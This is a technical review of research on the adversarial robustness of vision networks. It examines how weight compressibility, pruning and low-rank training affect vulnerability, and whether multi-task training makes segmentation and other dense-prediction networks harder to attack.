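| Singular values | Frobenius norm | Largest stretch | Length of clean output | Change caused by δ | Change relative to clean output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

The first two matrices have the same Frobenius norm, but the second doubles any perturbation that lies along its one strong direction. The third is the first with three singular values removed and the fourth left unchanged. Its largest singular value is still 1, so it amplifies no perturbation more than the first does.

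Barsbey and colleagues analyse the change from the first matrix to the second, where the surviving value grows to keep the Frobenius norm constant. Their result is compatible with theorems like Guo and colleagues', because in those theorems pruning leaves the surviving weights unchanged, which is closer to the change from the first matrix to the third.

Neither result settles how robust the network is. The third matrix is the second one halved, and a later layer could undo the halving, so networks containing either matrix could make identical predictions. With both matrices, δ changes the output by half the clean output's length, because each matrix discards three of the clean input's four coordinates and keeps the one under attack. If the clean input were (2, 0, 0, 0), the relative change would be 25% for all three matrices. The harm depends on how much of the useful signal lies in the weakened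 directions, and a bound on the largest stretch doesn't measure that. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about features rather than weights in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks*, and prove that robustness can fall as the number of input values grows.

### The definition and the two bounds

To measure concentration, Barsbey and colleagues list the sizes of a layer's components in a vector θ. Let θₖ be the same vector with everything except its k largest entries set to zero. Then θ is (q, k, r)-compressible if

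‖θ − θₖ‖_q / ‖θ‖_q ≤ r,

which means that the discarded entries make up at most a share r of the total, measured in the ℓq norm. For neuron compressibility, each entry of θ is the ℓ1 norm of one row of W, and a row holds one neuron's incoming weights. For spectral compressibility, the entries are the singular values. Doubling all the weights changes neither measure.

A second number, the spread β, measures how uneven the k largest entries are. The smallest of them is (1 − β) times the largest. The vectors (10, 2, 1, 1) and (6, 6, 1, 1) both have 12/14 of their total in the top two entries, but the first has a spread of 0.8 and the second has a spread of 0.

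For a layer with h inputs and h outputs, the two bounds are

‖W‖₂ ≤ (1 − r)/(1 − β) · (√h / k) · ‖W‖_F

for spectral compressibility, and

‖W‖_∞ ≤ (1 − r)/(1 − β) · ((√(hm) + hs) / k) · ‖W‖_F

for neuron compressibility. Here ‖W‖_F is the Frobenius norm. ‖W‖₂ is the largest singular value. ‖W‖_∞ is the largest ℓ1 norm of any row, which is the most the layer can stretch a perturbation measured in ℓ∞. The numbers m and s describe the weights inside each row: m of them dominate, and the rest make up a share s of the row's ℓ2 length. Both bounds grow when fewer components dominate the layer (smaller k) or when the dominant ones are less equal (larger β).

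A larger upper bound doesn't prove that the layer stretches anything more. Between the first two matrices in the table, the spectral bound rises from 1 to 4, while the true stretch rises only from 1 to 2. But the paper's appendix also has a lower bound,

‖W‖₂ ≥ √((1 − hr²)/k) · ‖W‖_F,

which gives exactly 1 and 2 for those matrices. At a fixed Frobenius norm, then, strong spectral concentration really does force a layer to stretch some direction more.

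Multiplying the layers' bounds gives a very loose bound for the whole network, because it assumes that the direction each layer stretches most feeds exactly into the direction the next layer stretches most. If the two directions are perpendicular, the second layer may wipe out what the first amplified. Barsbey and colleagues therefore multiply by a correction factor, at most 1, for how well the dominant directions of neighbouring layers line up. Call the resulting bound on the Lipschitz constant of all layers before the last L̂, and the last layer's weights C. For a classifier with two classes and the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes), they prove that

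average loss under attack ≤ average clean loss + ε · L̂ · ‖C‖,

using the ℓ1 norm of C against an ℓ∞ attacker and the ℓ2 norm against an ℓ2 attacker.

They checked the formula on small networks with two hidden layers, trained to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They varied the rank of the weight matrices and found a correlation of 0.947 between the bound and the measured gap between the loss under attack and the clean loss. The bound was about ten times the real gap, so it can rank these networks but is too loose to be a useful guarantee. The correlation also supports the formula less than it seems to, because only the rank varied, and any quantity that changes steadily with rank would correlate well with the gap. The alignment factors showed no consistent trend as compressibility rose, although the layers' norms grew as expected.

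### Normally trained networks

In the first experiment, a direct test of the mechanism, Barsbey and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 400 units on MNIST. They penalized the sum of the singular values and rescaled the weights after every step to keep the Frobenius norm constant. As the penalty grew, the networks kept their accuracy with more singular values removed, but their robust accuracy fell sharply. The perturbations lined up more with the dominant singular directions and changed the hidden layer's output by a larger fraction of its length. This last measurement matters most because it is the relative change in the table above, which a growing stretch alone would not have established.

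They also followed individual attacks on a similar CIFAR-10 network. On one image, PGD settled on a strong direction within six steps. A black-box attack that estimates gradients from the network's scores also found the vulnerable directions, but took about 200 steps.

For the larger experiments they concentrated the weights in two ways. Group lasso adds the sum of the rows' ℓ2 lengths to the training loss, which drives weak neurons towards zero. Low-rank factorisation limits the rank of each weight matrix. Using Auto-PGD, they attacked the group-lasso networks mainly under ℓ∞ and the low-rank networks mainly under ℓ2. Robust accuracy fell as concentration increased in fully connected networks and in a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The same pattern appeared in VGG16 on CIFAR-100, a wide ResNet on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), ViT (a transformer-based image classifier) and CLIP (a model that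 matches images with text). They fine-tuned CLIP on captioned photographs with a sparsity penalty, then had it classify images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, without training it on that task.

In the two ResNets, robustness rose slightly at the lowest levels of neuron compressibility before declining, while VGG16 showed no such rise. Results on ResNet18 were similar under FGSM, Square Attack and AutoAttack, so the finding doesn't depend on one attack.

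The paper gives exact figures for two pretrained transformers. Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT on CIFAR-10 and a Swin Transformer, a related design, on SVHN, with increasingly strong penalties on the number of active neurons:

| Penalty strength | ViT, clean | ViT, under attack | Swin, clean | Swin, under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.001 | 92.6% | 36.2% | 87.7% | 36.0% |
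| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

Swin is the clearer case because its robust accuracy drops by 30 points while its clean accuracy drops by less than two. ViT's clean accuracy also drops, but that accounts for only part of the drop in its robust accuracy. At the two weakest penalties, both networks lose at most three points of robust accuracy, so mild concentration does little harm here.

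For normally trained networks, Barsbey and colleagues used a quarter of the standard perturbation budgets, 2/255 instead of 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.125 instead of 0.5 under ℓ2. At the standard budgets, there would have been almost no robust accuracy to compare. A ViT trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images had 11.1% robust accuracy at 2/255, 0.2% at 4/255 and none at 8/255. The smaller budgets are a reasonable way to detect an effect, but its practical importance is limited because an attacker with the standard budget defeats a normally trained network whether or not its weights are concentrated.

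### Why ordinary group lasso can help at first

Ordinary group lasso concentrates the weights in fewer neurons, which raises the bound, but it also shrinks the weights overall, which lowers it. To isolate the first effect, Barsbey and colleagues rescaled the fully connected networks to a constant Frobenius norm during training. For the ResNet18, they modified the penalty to be the ratio of the ℓ1 norm of the row lengths to their ℓ2 norm, which doesn't change when all the weights shrink by the same factor.

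As the ordinary group lasso penalty grew, the ResNet18 first became slightly more robust and then less so. At low strengths the shrinking outweighs the concentration, and at higher strengths the reverse happens. A developer who uses a light penalty could therefore see a gain in robustness and wrongly credit it to sparsity.

Weights can become concentrated without any penalty. In another experiment, Barsbey and colleagues raised the initial learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Robustness to ℓ∞ attacks improved at first, but the improvement disappeared once the higher rate began to increase neuron compressibility.

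### Adversarial training, transfer and universal perturbations

Barsbey and colleagues trained networks with half of each batch made adversarial using PGD, and tested them at the full budgets of 8/255 and 0.5. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy overall, but the more compressible networks were still easier to attack under both norms. This is stronger evidence than the results for normally trained networks, because it holds at budgets that people use to compare defences.

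The vulnerability also persisted when the task changed. ResNet18 networks were trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with increasing neuron compressibility. Every layer except the last was then frozen, and a new last layer was trained to recognise the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Networks with more concentrated weights were less robust on CIFAR-10 too, although the new training had no sparsity penalty. A model that reuses a compressible network's layers may therefore be vulnerable as well.

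A universal perturbation is a single change that fools a network on many different images. The theory implies that concentration should make such perturbations easier to find, because the strong directions are properties of the weights, not of a particular image. Larger weights without concentration should weaken the network only against ordinary attacks. Barsbey and colleagues tested this by increasing either the concentration or the Frobenius norm while controlling the other. In both fully connected networks and the ResNet18, both changes lowered accuracy under ordinary attacks, but only concentration made the networks more vulnerable to universal perturbations. Conversely, training a ResNet18 against universal perturbations reduced the spread of its dominant filters far more than training against ordinary ones. These results are the most persuasive support for the mechanism, because a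 general loss of quality in the more compressible networks wouldn't explain the difference between the two kinds of attack.

### What happens after pruning, and some remedies

Developers concentrate weights in order to prune, so the relevant comparison is between two pruned networks. Barsbey and colleagues adversarially trained an ordinary ResNet18 and a compressible one on CIFAR-10, then removed filters from each. Whether pruned or not, the compressible network had lower clean and robust accuracy than the unpruned ordinary network. But the ordinary network deteriorated faster as they removed more filters, and at high pruning ratios the compressible network was better on both measures. Concentrating the weights first can therefore still be the safer choice for someone who has to prune heavily.

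When networks were fine-tuned after pruning, robust accuracy fell much faster than clean accuracy as the pruning ratio rose, even when the fine-tuning was adversarial. This conflicts with Jordao and Pedrini, who had found small gains in robustness to FGSM attacks after removing filters and fine-tuning on clean images.

The bounds suggest several remedies, and Barsbey and colleagues tried three:

- They set the same limit on the discarded share r for every layer, instead of removing the same fraction of filters from each. Layers with evenly spread weights then lose fewer filters.
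- They penalised differences in size among the largest 5% of filters in each layer, which reduces the spread β without making the network harder to prune.
- They penalised alignment between the dominant directions of neighbouring layers.

The first two remedies, used in pruning the ResNet18, gave it higher clean and robust accuracy at the same pruning ratio. The third made compressible networks more robust. Barsbey and colleagues doubt that any remedy can remove the danger completely. They recommend moderate pruning combined with other ways of shrinking a network, such as storing each weight with fewer bits.

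They also examined two published methods for pruning filters without losing robustness, HARP and grouped kernel pruning. Neither method is designed to limit how much a layer can stretch its input, but networks pruned with either had smaller ℓ∞ operator norms (‖W‖_∞ above) than their baselines. Adversarial training could explain the difference for HARP, because HARP uses it and its baseline did not, but grouped kernel pruning doesn't use adversarial training.

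### Sparsity within a neuron

Unstructured sparsity enters the ℓ∞ bound through m, the number of weights that dominate each row. A smaller m lowers the bound, whereas greater neuron compressibility raises it. Of two rows with the same ℓ2 length, the one dominated by fewer weights tends to have the smaller ℓ1 norm, and the same reasoning applied to Guo and colleagues' linear classifiers. The spectral bound does not include m, so sparsity within a row should help against an ℓ∞ attacker but not against an ℓ2 attacker.

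In the paper's appendix, Barsbey and colleagues report training small fully connected networks with an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty offset the harm from neuron compressibility under ℓ∞ attacks, but not the harm from spectral compressibility. It also shrinks the weights, but that alone doesn't seem to explain the benefit, since smaller weights should have helped in both cases.

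Wang, Ding and colleagues (2018) compared the removal of individual weights with the removal of filters in *Adversarial Robustness of Pruned Neural Networks*, the early study that Pavlitska and colleagues discounted. They trained a three-layer convolutional network on MNIST, removed the smallest weights or filters in one go, and fine-tuned what remained. For each method they kept the smallest network that had lost no clean accuracy:

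| Normally trained network | Clean | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 0.3 | PGD, ε = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 99.0% | 70.3% | 13.6% | 0.3% |
| 98% of weights removed | 99.0% | 47.1% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| 75% of filters removed | 98.8% | 52.8% | 8.5% | 0.0% |

The losses under FGSM don't contradict Guo and colleagues, who also found that robustness fell at extreme sparsity. Wang and colleagues pruned as far as they could without hurting clean accuracy, which favored extreme sparsity.

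The difference between pruning weights and pruning filters appeared when Wang and colleagues combined pruning with PGD training. The full MNIST network had 92.5% accuracy under PGD attack. Removing 85% of its weights lowered that by half a point, while removing 40% of its filters lowered it by more than five points, and removing 65% of them by seventeen. But a larger network, a wide ResNet trained with PGD on CIFAR-10, went from 47.1% to 47.3% after losing 70% of its weights, and to 47.8% after losing half its filters. They suspect that robust classification needs spare capacity, because the network has to classify a whole region around each image correctly. A larger network can lose more filters before it runs out of that capacity.

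### Low-rank training

Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of weakness in networks trained with low-rank weight matrices from the start. In *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints*, they trace it to the condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one. In a LeNet-5 on MNIST, the condition numbers grew moderately during ordinary training but exploded during low-rank training. They attribute this to the remaining singular values growing very large to make up for the missing parameters. If so, low-rank training pushes a network towards the second matrix in the earlier example rather than the third.

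Their method, CondLR, writes each matrix as USVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and S is a small square matrix. After each step it moves the singular values of S into a narrow band, so that the condition number stays below a chosen limit. They tested it on a VGG16 trained normally on CIFAR-10, using FGSM with ε = 0.006, or about 1.5/255:

| Network | Parameters removed | Clean | FGSM |
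| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0% | 90.9% | 46.4% |
| Full size, condition number 1 | 0% | 89.7% | 45.1% |
| Plain low-rank | 50% | 90.0% | 38.6% |
| CondLR, condition number 1 | 50% | 91.3% | 41.6% |
| CondLR, condition number up to 1.1 | 50% | 91.2% | 52.1% |
| Plain low-rank | 80% | 88.1% | 32.3% |
| CondLR, condition number 1 | 80% | 90.5% | 42.4% |
| CondLR, condition number up to 1.1 | 80% | 90.6% | 37.6% |

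Low rank alone lowered robustness by 8 to 14 points, and CondLR recovered some or all of the loss. But the condition number can't be the whole explanation. The full-size network with a perfect condition number was slightly less robust than the ordinary one. Relaxing the limit on the condition number from 1 to 1.1 raised robustness by more than ten points at 50% compression but lowered it by almost five at 80%. The condition number also doesn't measure the size of the surviving singular values. Matrices with singular values (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0) both have a condition number of 1 by this definition. The attack was a single FGSM step at a small budget, so the differences might grow or vanish under PGD.

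A later paper, *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), replaces the hard limit with a penalty on uneven singular values. At similar compression, networks whose U and V had perpendicular columns were more accurate under an ℓ2 version of FGSM than low-rank networks without this constraint.

### Moderate and extreme sparsity

In *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) use the condition number to reconcile the conflicting results on unstructured pruning. They argue that moderate sparsity helps by lowering the Lipschitz constant, as in Guo and colleagues' theorem, but that extreme sparsity leaves whole rows or columns of a weight matrix empty. They count such a matrix as having an infinite condition number, and expect the network to become fragile.

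Their theorem doesn't establish this. It states that

½ · L / ‖W‖ ≤ κ(W),

where L is the local Lipschitz constant and κ is the condition number. The proof treats the network as a single linear map, y = Wx, and for such a map L is never more than 2‖W‖. The left side is therefore at most 1, and a condition number is always at least 1, so the inequality holds for every matrix, sparse or dense.

The experiments are more informative. Feng and colleagues pruned a large wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 using adversarial training at 8/255, with and without an extra penalty meant to control the condition number. Without the penalty, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.9% at 90% sparsity and 45.6% at 95%, a drop of 4.3 points. With the penalty, it was 54.1% and 53.5%, a drop of only 0.6 points. But the gain may come from smaller weights, as in the early stages of Barsbey and colleagues' group lasso, rather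 than from a better condition number. The penalty is a sum of logarithms of the layers' squared Frobenius norms, so it encourages smaller weights, which limits the largest singular value but doesn't directly raise the smallest.

The evidence that moderate sparsity helps is weaker still. Feng and colleagues report that their network's accuracy under PGD rose from 68.7% when dense to 72.8% at 90% sparsity. But their main results give 57.6% for the same architecture, dataset, attack and sparsity, and they don't explain the difference.

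## The case that training on several tasks makes networks harder to attack

Mao and colleagues argue that a single change to the image can't easily spoil every output of a multi-task network, because a change that damages one output may not affect another or may even improve it. They also claim that learning a second task protects the first when an attacker targets only the first. That claim needs separate evidence, because the attacker no longer has to compromise between tasks.

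Researchers disagree about how well established the benefit is. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes it as quite well explored. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, call multi-task training very promising, but say it is unclear how many tasks a network needs and whether the gains extend to other tasks and datasets. A replication, *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, found that adding tasks blindly gives a false sense of robustness.

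### How the gradients of several tasks cancel

In the theory, M tasks share a backbone and count equally, so the combined loss is the average of the task losses. If rᵢ is the gradient of task i's loss with respect to the image, the combined gradient is

R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M) / M.

The first-order rule implies that an attacker with a small ℓ2 budget ε can raise the combined loss by about ε times the length of R. Mao and colleagues define the network's adversarial vulnerability as the average of this increase over the dataset.

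Take two tasks whose gradients both have length 1. If the gradients point the same way, R also has length 1, and the second task makes no difference. If they are perpendicular, R has length 0.71. If they point in opposite directions, R is zero, and any small change that raises one loss lowers the other by the same amount.

For M tasks, the squared length of R is the sum of M squared lengths and M(M − 1) dot products between different gradients, all divided by M². Suppose that the squared lengths average σ² and the dot products average ρσ², so that ρ measures how similarly two tasks respond to changes in the image. Then

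average of ‖R‖² = σ² · (1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M,

and vulnerability is proportional to

√((1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M).

The theorem lets every pair of tasks have its own correlation, and this is the special case where they are all equal. Relative to a single task, vulnerability is:

| Number of tasks | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
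| 16 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.32 | 0.71 |

Training on four uncorrelated tasks halves the vulnerability. If the tasks have a correlation of 0.5, four of them reduce it only to 0.79 of its single-task value, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.71. Mao and colleagues conclude that several tasks are more robust together than one alone unless they are perfectly correlated. The formula is consistent with this, but at a correlation of 0.9 the vulnerability can fall by at most 5%.

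The formula also depends on averaging the losses. With four uncorrelated tasks, the joint attack raises each task's loss half as much as an attack on that task alone would. The total rise across the four tasks is therefore twice what a single-task attack achieves on its target.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers only attacks on all the tasks together. An attacker who targets only segmentation follows the gradient of the segmentation loss, which would stay the same if the other decoders were deleted. If joint training protects a single task, it must do so by changing the shared weights, which the theorem does not address.

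The choice of norm matters more than Mao and colleagues suggest. They prove the result for an ℓ2 attacker, "without loss of generality", but all their attacks use ℓ∞ budgets, for which the relevant quantity is the ℓ1 norm of R. Suppose two tasks have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). These are uncorrelated, and averaging them cuts the ℓ2 norm from 1 to 0.71. But the average, (0.5, 0.5), has an ℓ1 norm of 1, the same as each gradient. An ℓ∞ attacker can change both pixels by the full ε, so it can attack tasks that depend on different pixels as strongly together as separately. For the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are also uncorrelated, averaging halves the ℓ1 norm. The benefit against an ℓ∞ attacker therefore depends on whether the tasks' gradients have opposite signs at the same pixels, which ρ alone doesn't determine.

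The theorem also assumes that the gradients of all tasks have the same distribution, and therefore the same typical size. Suppose instead that four tasks have perpendicular gradients, one of length 10 and three of length 1. The joint attack then raises the loss of each task with a short gradient only 10% as much as an attack on that task alone would. For the task with the long gradient the figure is 98.5%, so it gets almost no protection.

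Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning*, found this kind of imbalance in networks that perform segmentation, depth estimation and surface-normal prediction (the direction each surface faces) on NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes. Attacking the summed losses did much the same damage as attacking segmentation alone. They then balanced the attack by dividing each task's gradient by that task's current loss before adding the gradients. In a network whose tasks shared the whole backbone, Auto-PGD on the summed losses worsened the tasks' scores by an average of 67%, and the balanced version by 109%. Part of the apparent difficulty of attacking every task at once therefore came from poor weighting of the tasks in the attack.

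Two other assumptions are less serious, or at least easier to fix. Mao and colleagues assume that each task's gradient with respect to the image averages zero over the dataset because the model has converged. Convergence concerns the gradient with respect to the weights, so it doesn't guarantee this. But the formula above holds either way, because it uses average dot products instead of covariances. They also assume very small perturbations, as the first-order rule requires.

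That rule describes only the loss, so it doesn't support Mao and colleagues' remark that no adversarial example could fool infinitely many uncorrelated tasks. A tiny rise in loss is enough to change an answer that was already close to the decision boundary.

### Pixels as tasks

Earlier researchers had found segmentation networks harder to attack than classifiers. Mao and colleagues explain this by treating every output pixel as a task. To test the idea, they attacked random subsets of the output pixels of a segmentation network already trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and averaged the results over 20 samples. As the subsets grew, the ℓ2 norm of the combined gradient fell, and accuracy under FGSM and PGD rose. The gains were fastest when there were few pixels, which they say is partly because a few random pixels tend to be far apart and therefore less correlated.

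Correlation between pixels greatly limits how much vulnerability falls. If all 231,200 pixels of a 680 × 340 output were uncorrelated, vulnerability would fall by a factor of about 480, but with an average correlation of 0.1 it would fall by a factor of about three.

This experiment keeps the weights fixed and changes only the attacker's target, so it supports the idea that spoiling many output pixels at once is harder than spoiling a few. It can't show that training on more outputs makes any given pixel harder to attack.

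Later work also casts doubt on the robustness that the theory was meant to explain. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, agree that flipping every pixel is a much harder optimisation problem than flipping one label, but they trace much of the difficulty to the cross-entropy loss. Its gradient is largest for pixels that the network already gets wrong, so the attack concentrates on those instead of the pixels that are still right. On the PASCAL VOC photographs, their attacks used losses that reduce or remove the influence of the wrong pixels, and cut a normally trained network's pixel accuracy from 93.4% to 4.9% at only 1/255. On Cityscapes, Halmosi and colleagues ran ten attacks on each image at 8/255 and reduced two normally trained networks from 93% pixel accuracy to 0.00%. Segmentation may still be somewhat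 harder to attack than classification, but it offers no real protection against an attacker who uses the right loss.

### Attacks on every task at once

For the joint attacks, Mao and colleagues trained networks on one to six tasks from Taskonomy, a set of indoor scenes labelled for many tasks. They began with segmentation and added depth, edges, keypoints, surface normals and reshading (how the scene would look under different lighting). The combined gradient generally became shorter as they added tasks. Depth was the exception, which they attributed to the large range of values it can take, so this is another case where the gradients differ in size. Under attack, the multi-task networks scored up to seven points higher than single-task ones on segmentation, and their error on other tasks was up to 60% lower.

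The gains were smaller on Cityscapes. Segmentation is scored there by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where the predicted and true regions for a class overlap, divided by the area they cover together, and averaged over all classes.

| Tasks | Segmentation, clean | Segmentation, PGD | Depth error, clean | Depth error, PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One task only | 44.77 | 15.75 | 1.82 | 6.81 |
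| Segmentation and depth | 46.53 | 16.01 | 1.78 | 6.08 |
| Segmentation, depth and image reconstruction | 45.82 | 16.36 | 1.96 | 5.81 |

With all three tasks, depth error under attack falls by 15%, but segmentation gains only 0.6 points. The comparison also favours the multi-task networks, because the attacker uses the whole budget on a single-task network's one output but has to divide it among a multi-task network's several outputs.

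A fairer control is a set of separate single-task networks that the attacker has to fool with one image. Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison with their balanced version of Auto-PGD and got opposite results on two datasets. On NYUv2, the attack worsened the scores of three separate networks by an average of 88%, against 109% for a network with a fully shared backbone. They conclude that sharing weights makes tasks more vulnerable, because a perturbation aimed at one task transfers more easily to the others. But on five Taskonomy tasks, the averages were 270% for the separate networks and 193% for the shared one. The shared networks also had far fewer parameters, so size could explain some of the difference on either dataset.

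### Attacks on a single task

Mao and colleagues tested whether an extra task protects the main one by training smaller networks on Cityscapes and attacking only the main task. The main task had a weight of 1 in training, and each auxiliary task had a much lower weight. For segmentation, the auxiliary weight was 0.001. The attacks had a perturbation budget of 4/255 and included FGSM, PGD, a momentum version of PGD, and Houdini, which is designed to lower the mIoU directly.

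| Attack | Segmentation only | With depth | With reconstruction | With both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48.58 | 48.61 | 49.61 | 48.19 |
| FGSM | 26.35 | 26.28 | 26.79 | 26.71 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 13.04 | 13.64 | 14.76 | 14.48 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 10.15 | 10.51 | 11.22 | 11.52 |
| Momentum, 100 steps | 9.90 | 10.17 | 10.93 | 11.24 |
| Houdini, 100 steps | 5.04 | 5.14 | 6.24 | 6.21 |

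Adding image reconstruction raises the score under 100-step PGD from 10.15 to 11.22. But it also raises the score on clean images by 1.03 points, so the network loses about as many points to the attack as the baseline does. The network with both auxiliary tasks is better evidence of robustness, because it scores 1.37 points above the baseline under attack despite scoring slightly lower on clean images. Even so, 100-step PGD removes about three quarters of every network's score. For depth, adding segmentation reduces the error under the same attack from 10.80 to 9.69 and barely changes the clean error.

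The broadest test used 11 Taskonomy tasks. Mao and colleagues paired each with every other as an auxiliary task, which gave 110 networks, and attacked the main task with 50 steps of PGD at 4/255. By their count, performance under attack improved in 90 of the 110 pairs, and the average change over all the pairs, including the failures, was a 10.23% improvement relative to the single-task network. On clean images, 70 pairs improved, by an average of 4.7% over all pairs. The changes under attack were:

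| Main task | Average change | Worst partner | Best partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Segmentation | +14.2% | +3.1% | +44.6% |
| Depth | +23.6% | −8.0% | +59.0% |
| Euclidean depth | +22.6% | −17.1% | +39.4% |
| 2D edges | +8.4% | +5.4% | +12.3% |
| 3D edges | +4.3% | −6.3% | +20.7% |
| 2D keypoints | +8.1% | +6.3% | +10.2% |
| 3D keypoints | +8.8% | −7.5% | +37.7% |
| Surface normals | +3.9% | −4.8% | +14.1% |
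| Reshading | +4.1% | −5.4% | +15.7% |
| Curvature | +15.3% | +2.8% | +22.4% |
| Image reconstruction | −0.9% | −5.1% | +2.6% |

The percentages can make small absolute changes look large. The 44.6% gain for segmentation when trained with depth is a rise in mIoU from 13.4 to 19.3, compared with 46.3 on clean images. Without the two depth tasks, the overall average would be much lower, at 7.4%. The baseline for one of those tasks is puzzling, because the Euclidean depth error is lower under attack (0.00485) than on clean images (0.00637), although an attack should increase it. A mislabelled unit might explain this and would not affect the percentages.

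A bigger difficulty is how Mao and colleagues set the auxiliary weights. According to their supplement, they tried 0.1 and 0.01 for each pair and kept whichever gave the better result under attack. They made no such selection for the single-task baseline. If the auxiliary tasks had no effect and the runs differed only by luck, the better of two runs would beat a single baseline run two times in three, or in about 73 of the 110 pairs. The reported 90 is higher than that, but much less striking than it would be against the 55 expected without selection.

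The ten pairs in each row also share one baseline, so a single unlucky baseline run would make every partner look helpful. For 2D keypoints, all ten partners improve the result by 6% to 10%. That could mean almost any second task helps, or that the baseline happened to be poor. Repeating the baseline runs would show which. Luck is less likely to explain the largest changes, such as the 59% reduction in depth error when segmentation is the partner.

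In *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training*, Klingner, Bär and Fingscheidt (2020) found a much larger gain on Cityscapes. They also trained their network to estimate depth from unlabelled driving videos, then discarded the depth decoder before testing, so attacks could target only segmentation. The extra task raised the mIoU on clean images from 63.5 to 67.4. Under FGSM with a budget of 4/255, the single-task network scored 29.6% of its clean mIoU and the multi-task network 52.2%, which is an mIoU of roughly 19 against 35. The multi-task network also did better under PGD.

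But the depth task added its own training images. The single-task network trained on 2,975 Cityscapes images, while the multi-task network also saw 28,937 frames from KITTI, another driving dataset. When Klingner and colleagues blocked the depth task's gradients from reaching the shared layers, the network still segmented clean images better than the baseline. The extra images could then affect those layers only through batch normalisation, which rescales signals using statistics from each batch. The researchers conclude that the benefit comes at least partly from more varied data. Their conclusion is about clean performance, but it could easily apply to robustness too.

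### Adding tasks to adversarial training

Mao and colleagues also combined the two methods, and found larger gains for segmentation than multi-task training had given by itself. All the Cityscapes networks below had adversarial training, and the attacks again had a budget of 4/255:

| Tasks | Segmentation, clean | Segmentation, PGD, 100 steps | Segmentation, Houdini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Segmentation only | 41.95 | 19.63 | 17.05 |
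| With depth | 43.27 | 21.96 | 19.45 |
| With reconstruction | 43.65 | 20.31 | 17.36 |
| With both | 43.26 | 21.83 | 19.16 |

Adversarial training alone nearly doubled the score under PGD, from 10.15 to 19.63, but lowered the score on clean images by 6.6 points. Adding a depth task raised the score under PGD by another 2.3 points and recovered 1.3 of the points lost on clean images. When depth was the main task, adding segmentation reduced the depth error under attack by 8.4%, from 2.85 to 2.61.

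Reconstruction helped segmentation more than depth did in normally trained networks, but depth helped more when the networks were adversarially trained. A developer therefore couldn't assume that the auxiliary task that tested best on normally trained networks would still be the best choice after adversarial training.

The multi-task networks also got more training. For each batch of images, the algorithm in the supplement attacks the main task and updates the weights, then attacks the main and auxiliary tasks together and updates the weights again. The single-task network gets only the first attack and update. Over the same 200 epochs, the multi-task network trains on twice as many adversarial batches, from two kinds of attack. Mao and colleagues present the greater variety of attacks as an advantage of their method, but the extra updates alone might have improved the single-task network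 too. Giving that network two attacks and two updates per batch would show how much of the gain comes from the second task.

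## The case that the choice of tasks matters more than their number

Salah Ghamizi and three colleagues at the University of Luxembourg re-tested the multi-task claim on 935 networks in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*. Each network had a main task and one or more auxiliary tasks, drawn from the 11 Taskonomy tasks that Mao and colleagues had used. The Luxembourg team concluded that extra tasks do not reliably make a network harder to attack, and that the choice of tasks matters more than their number. Zhang and colleagues say this overturns the earlier conclusion, but the Luxembourg team claimed only that its results limit how widely that conclusion applies.

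### Where the benefit held and where it did not

The networks had a shared ResNet18 backbone, and training weighted all tasks equally. The standard attack was PGD with 25 steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Auxiliary tasks did not reliably improve robustness to this attack, whether it targeted the main task or all tasks together. They did improve robustness to ℓ2 attacks, as Mao and colleagues' theorem predicts.

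But the ℓ2 attacks were also much weaker, because the paper gives both norms the same budget, 8/255. On a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels, an ℓ∞ attacker with that budget can make a change of ℓ2 length about 14, while the ℓ2 attacker is limited to 0.03. The theorem assumes very small changes, so it should hold best in this test. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether the norm or the size of the change made the difference.

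The team also varied the ℓ∞ budget from 4/255 to 32/255 and found no reliable benefit above 4/255. Mao and colleagues ran their single-task attacks at 4/255, so the two sets of results don't directly conflict. Larger backbones did worse, and with ResNet50 and ResNet152, 80% of the multi-task networks were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts when the attacker targeted one task.

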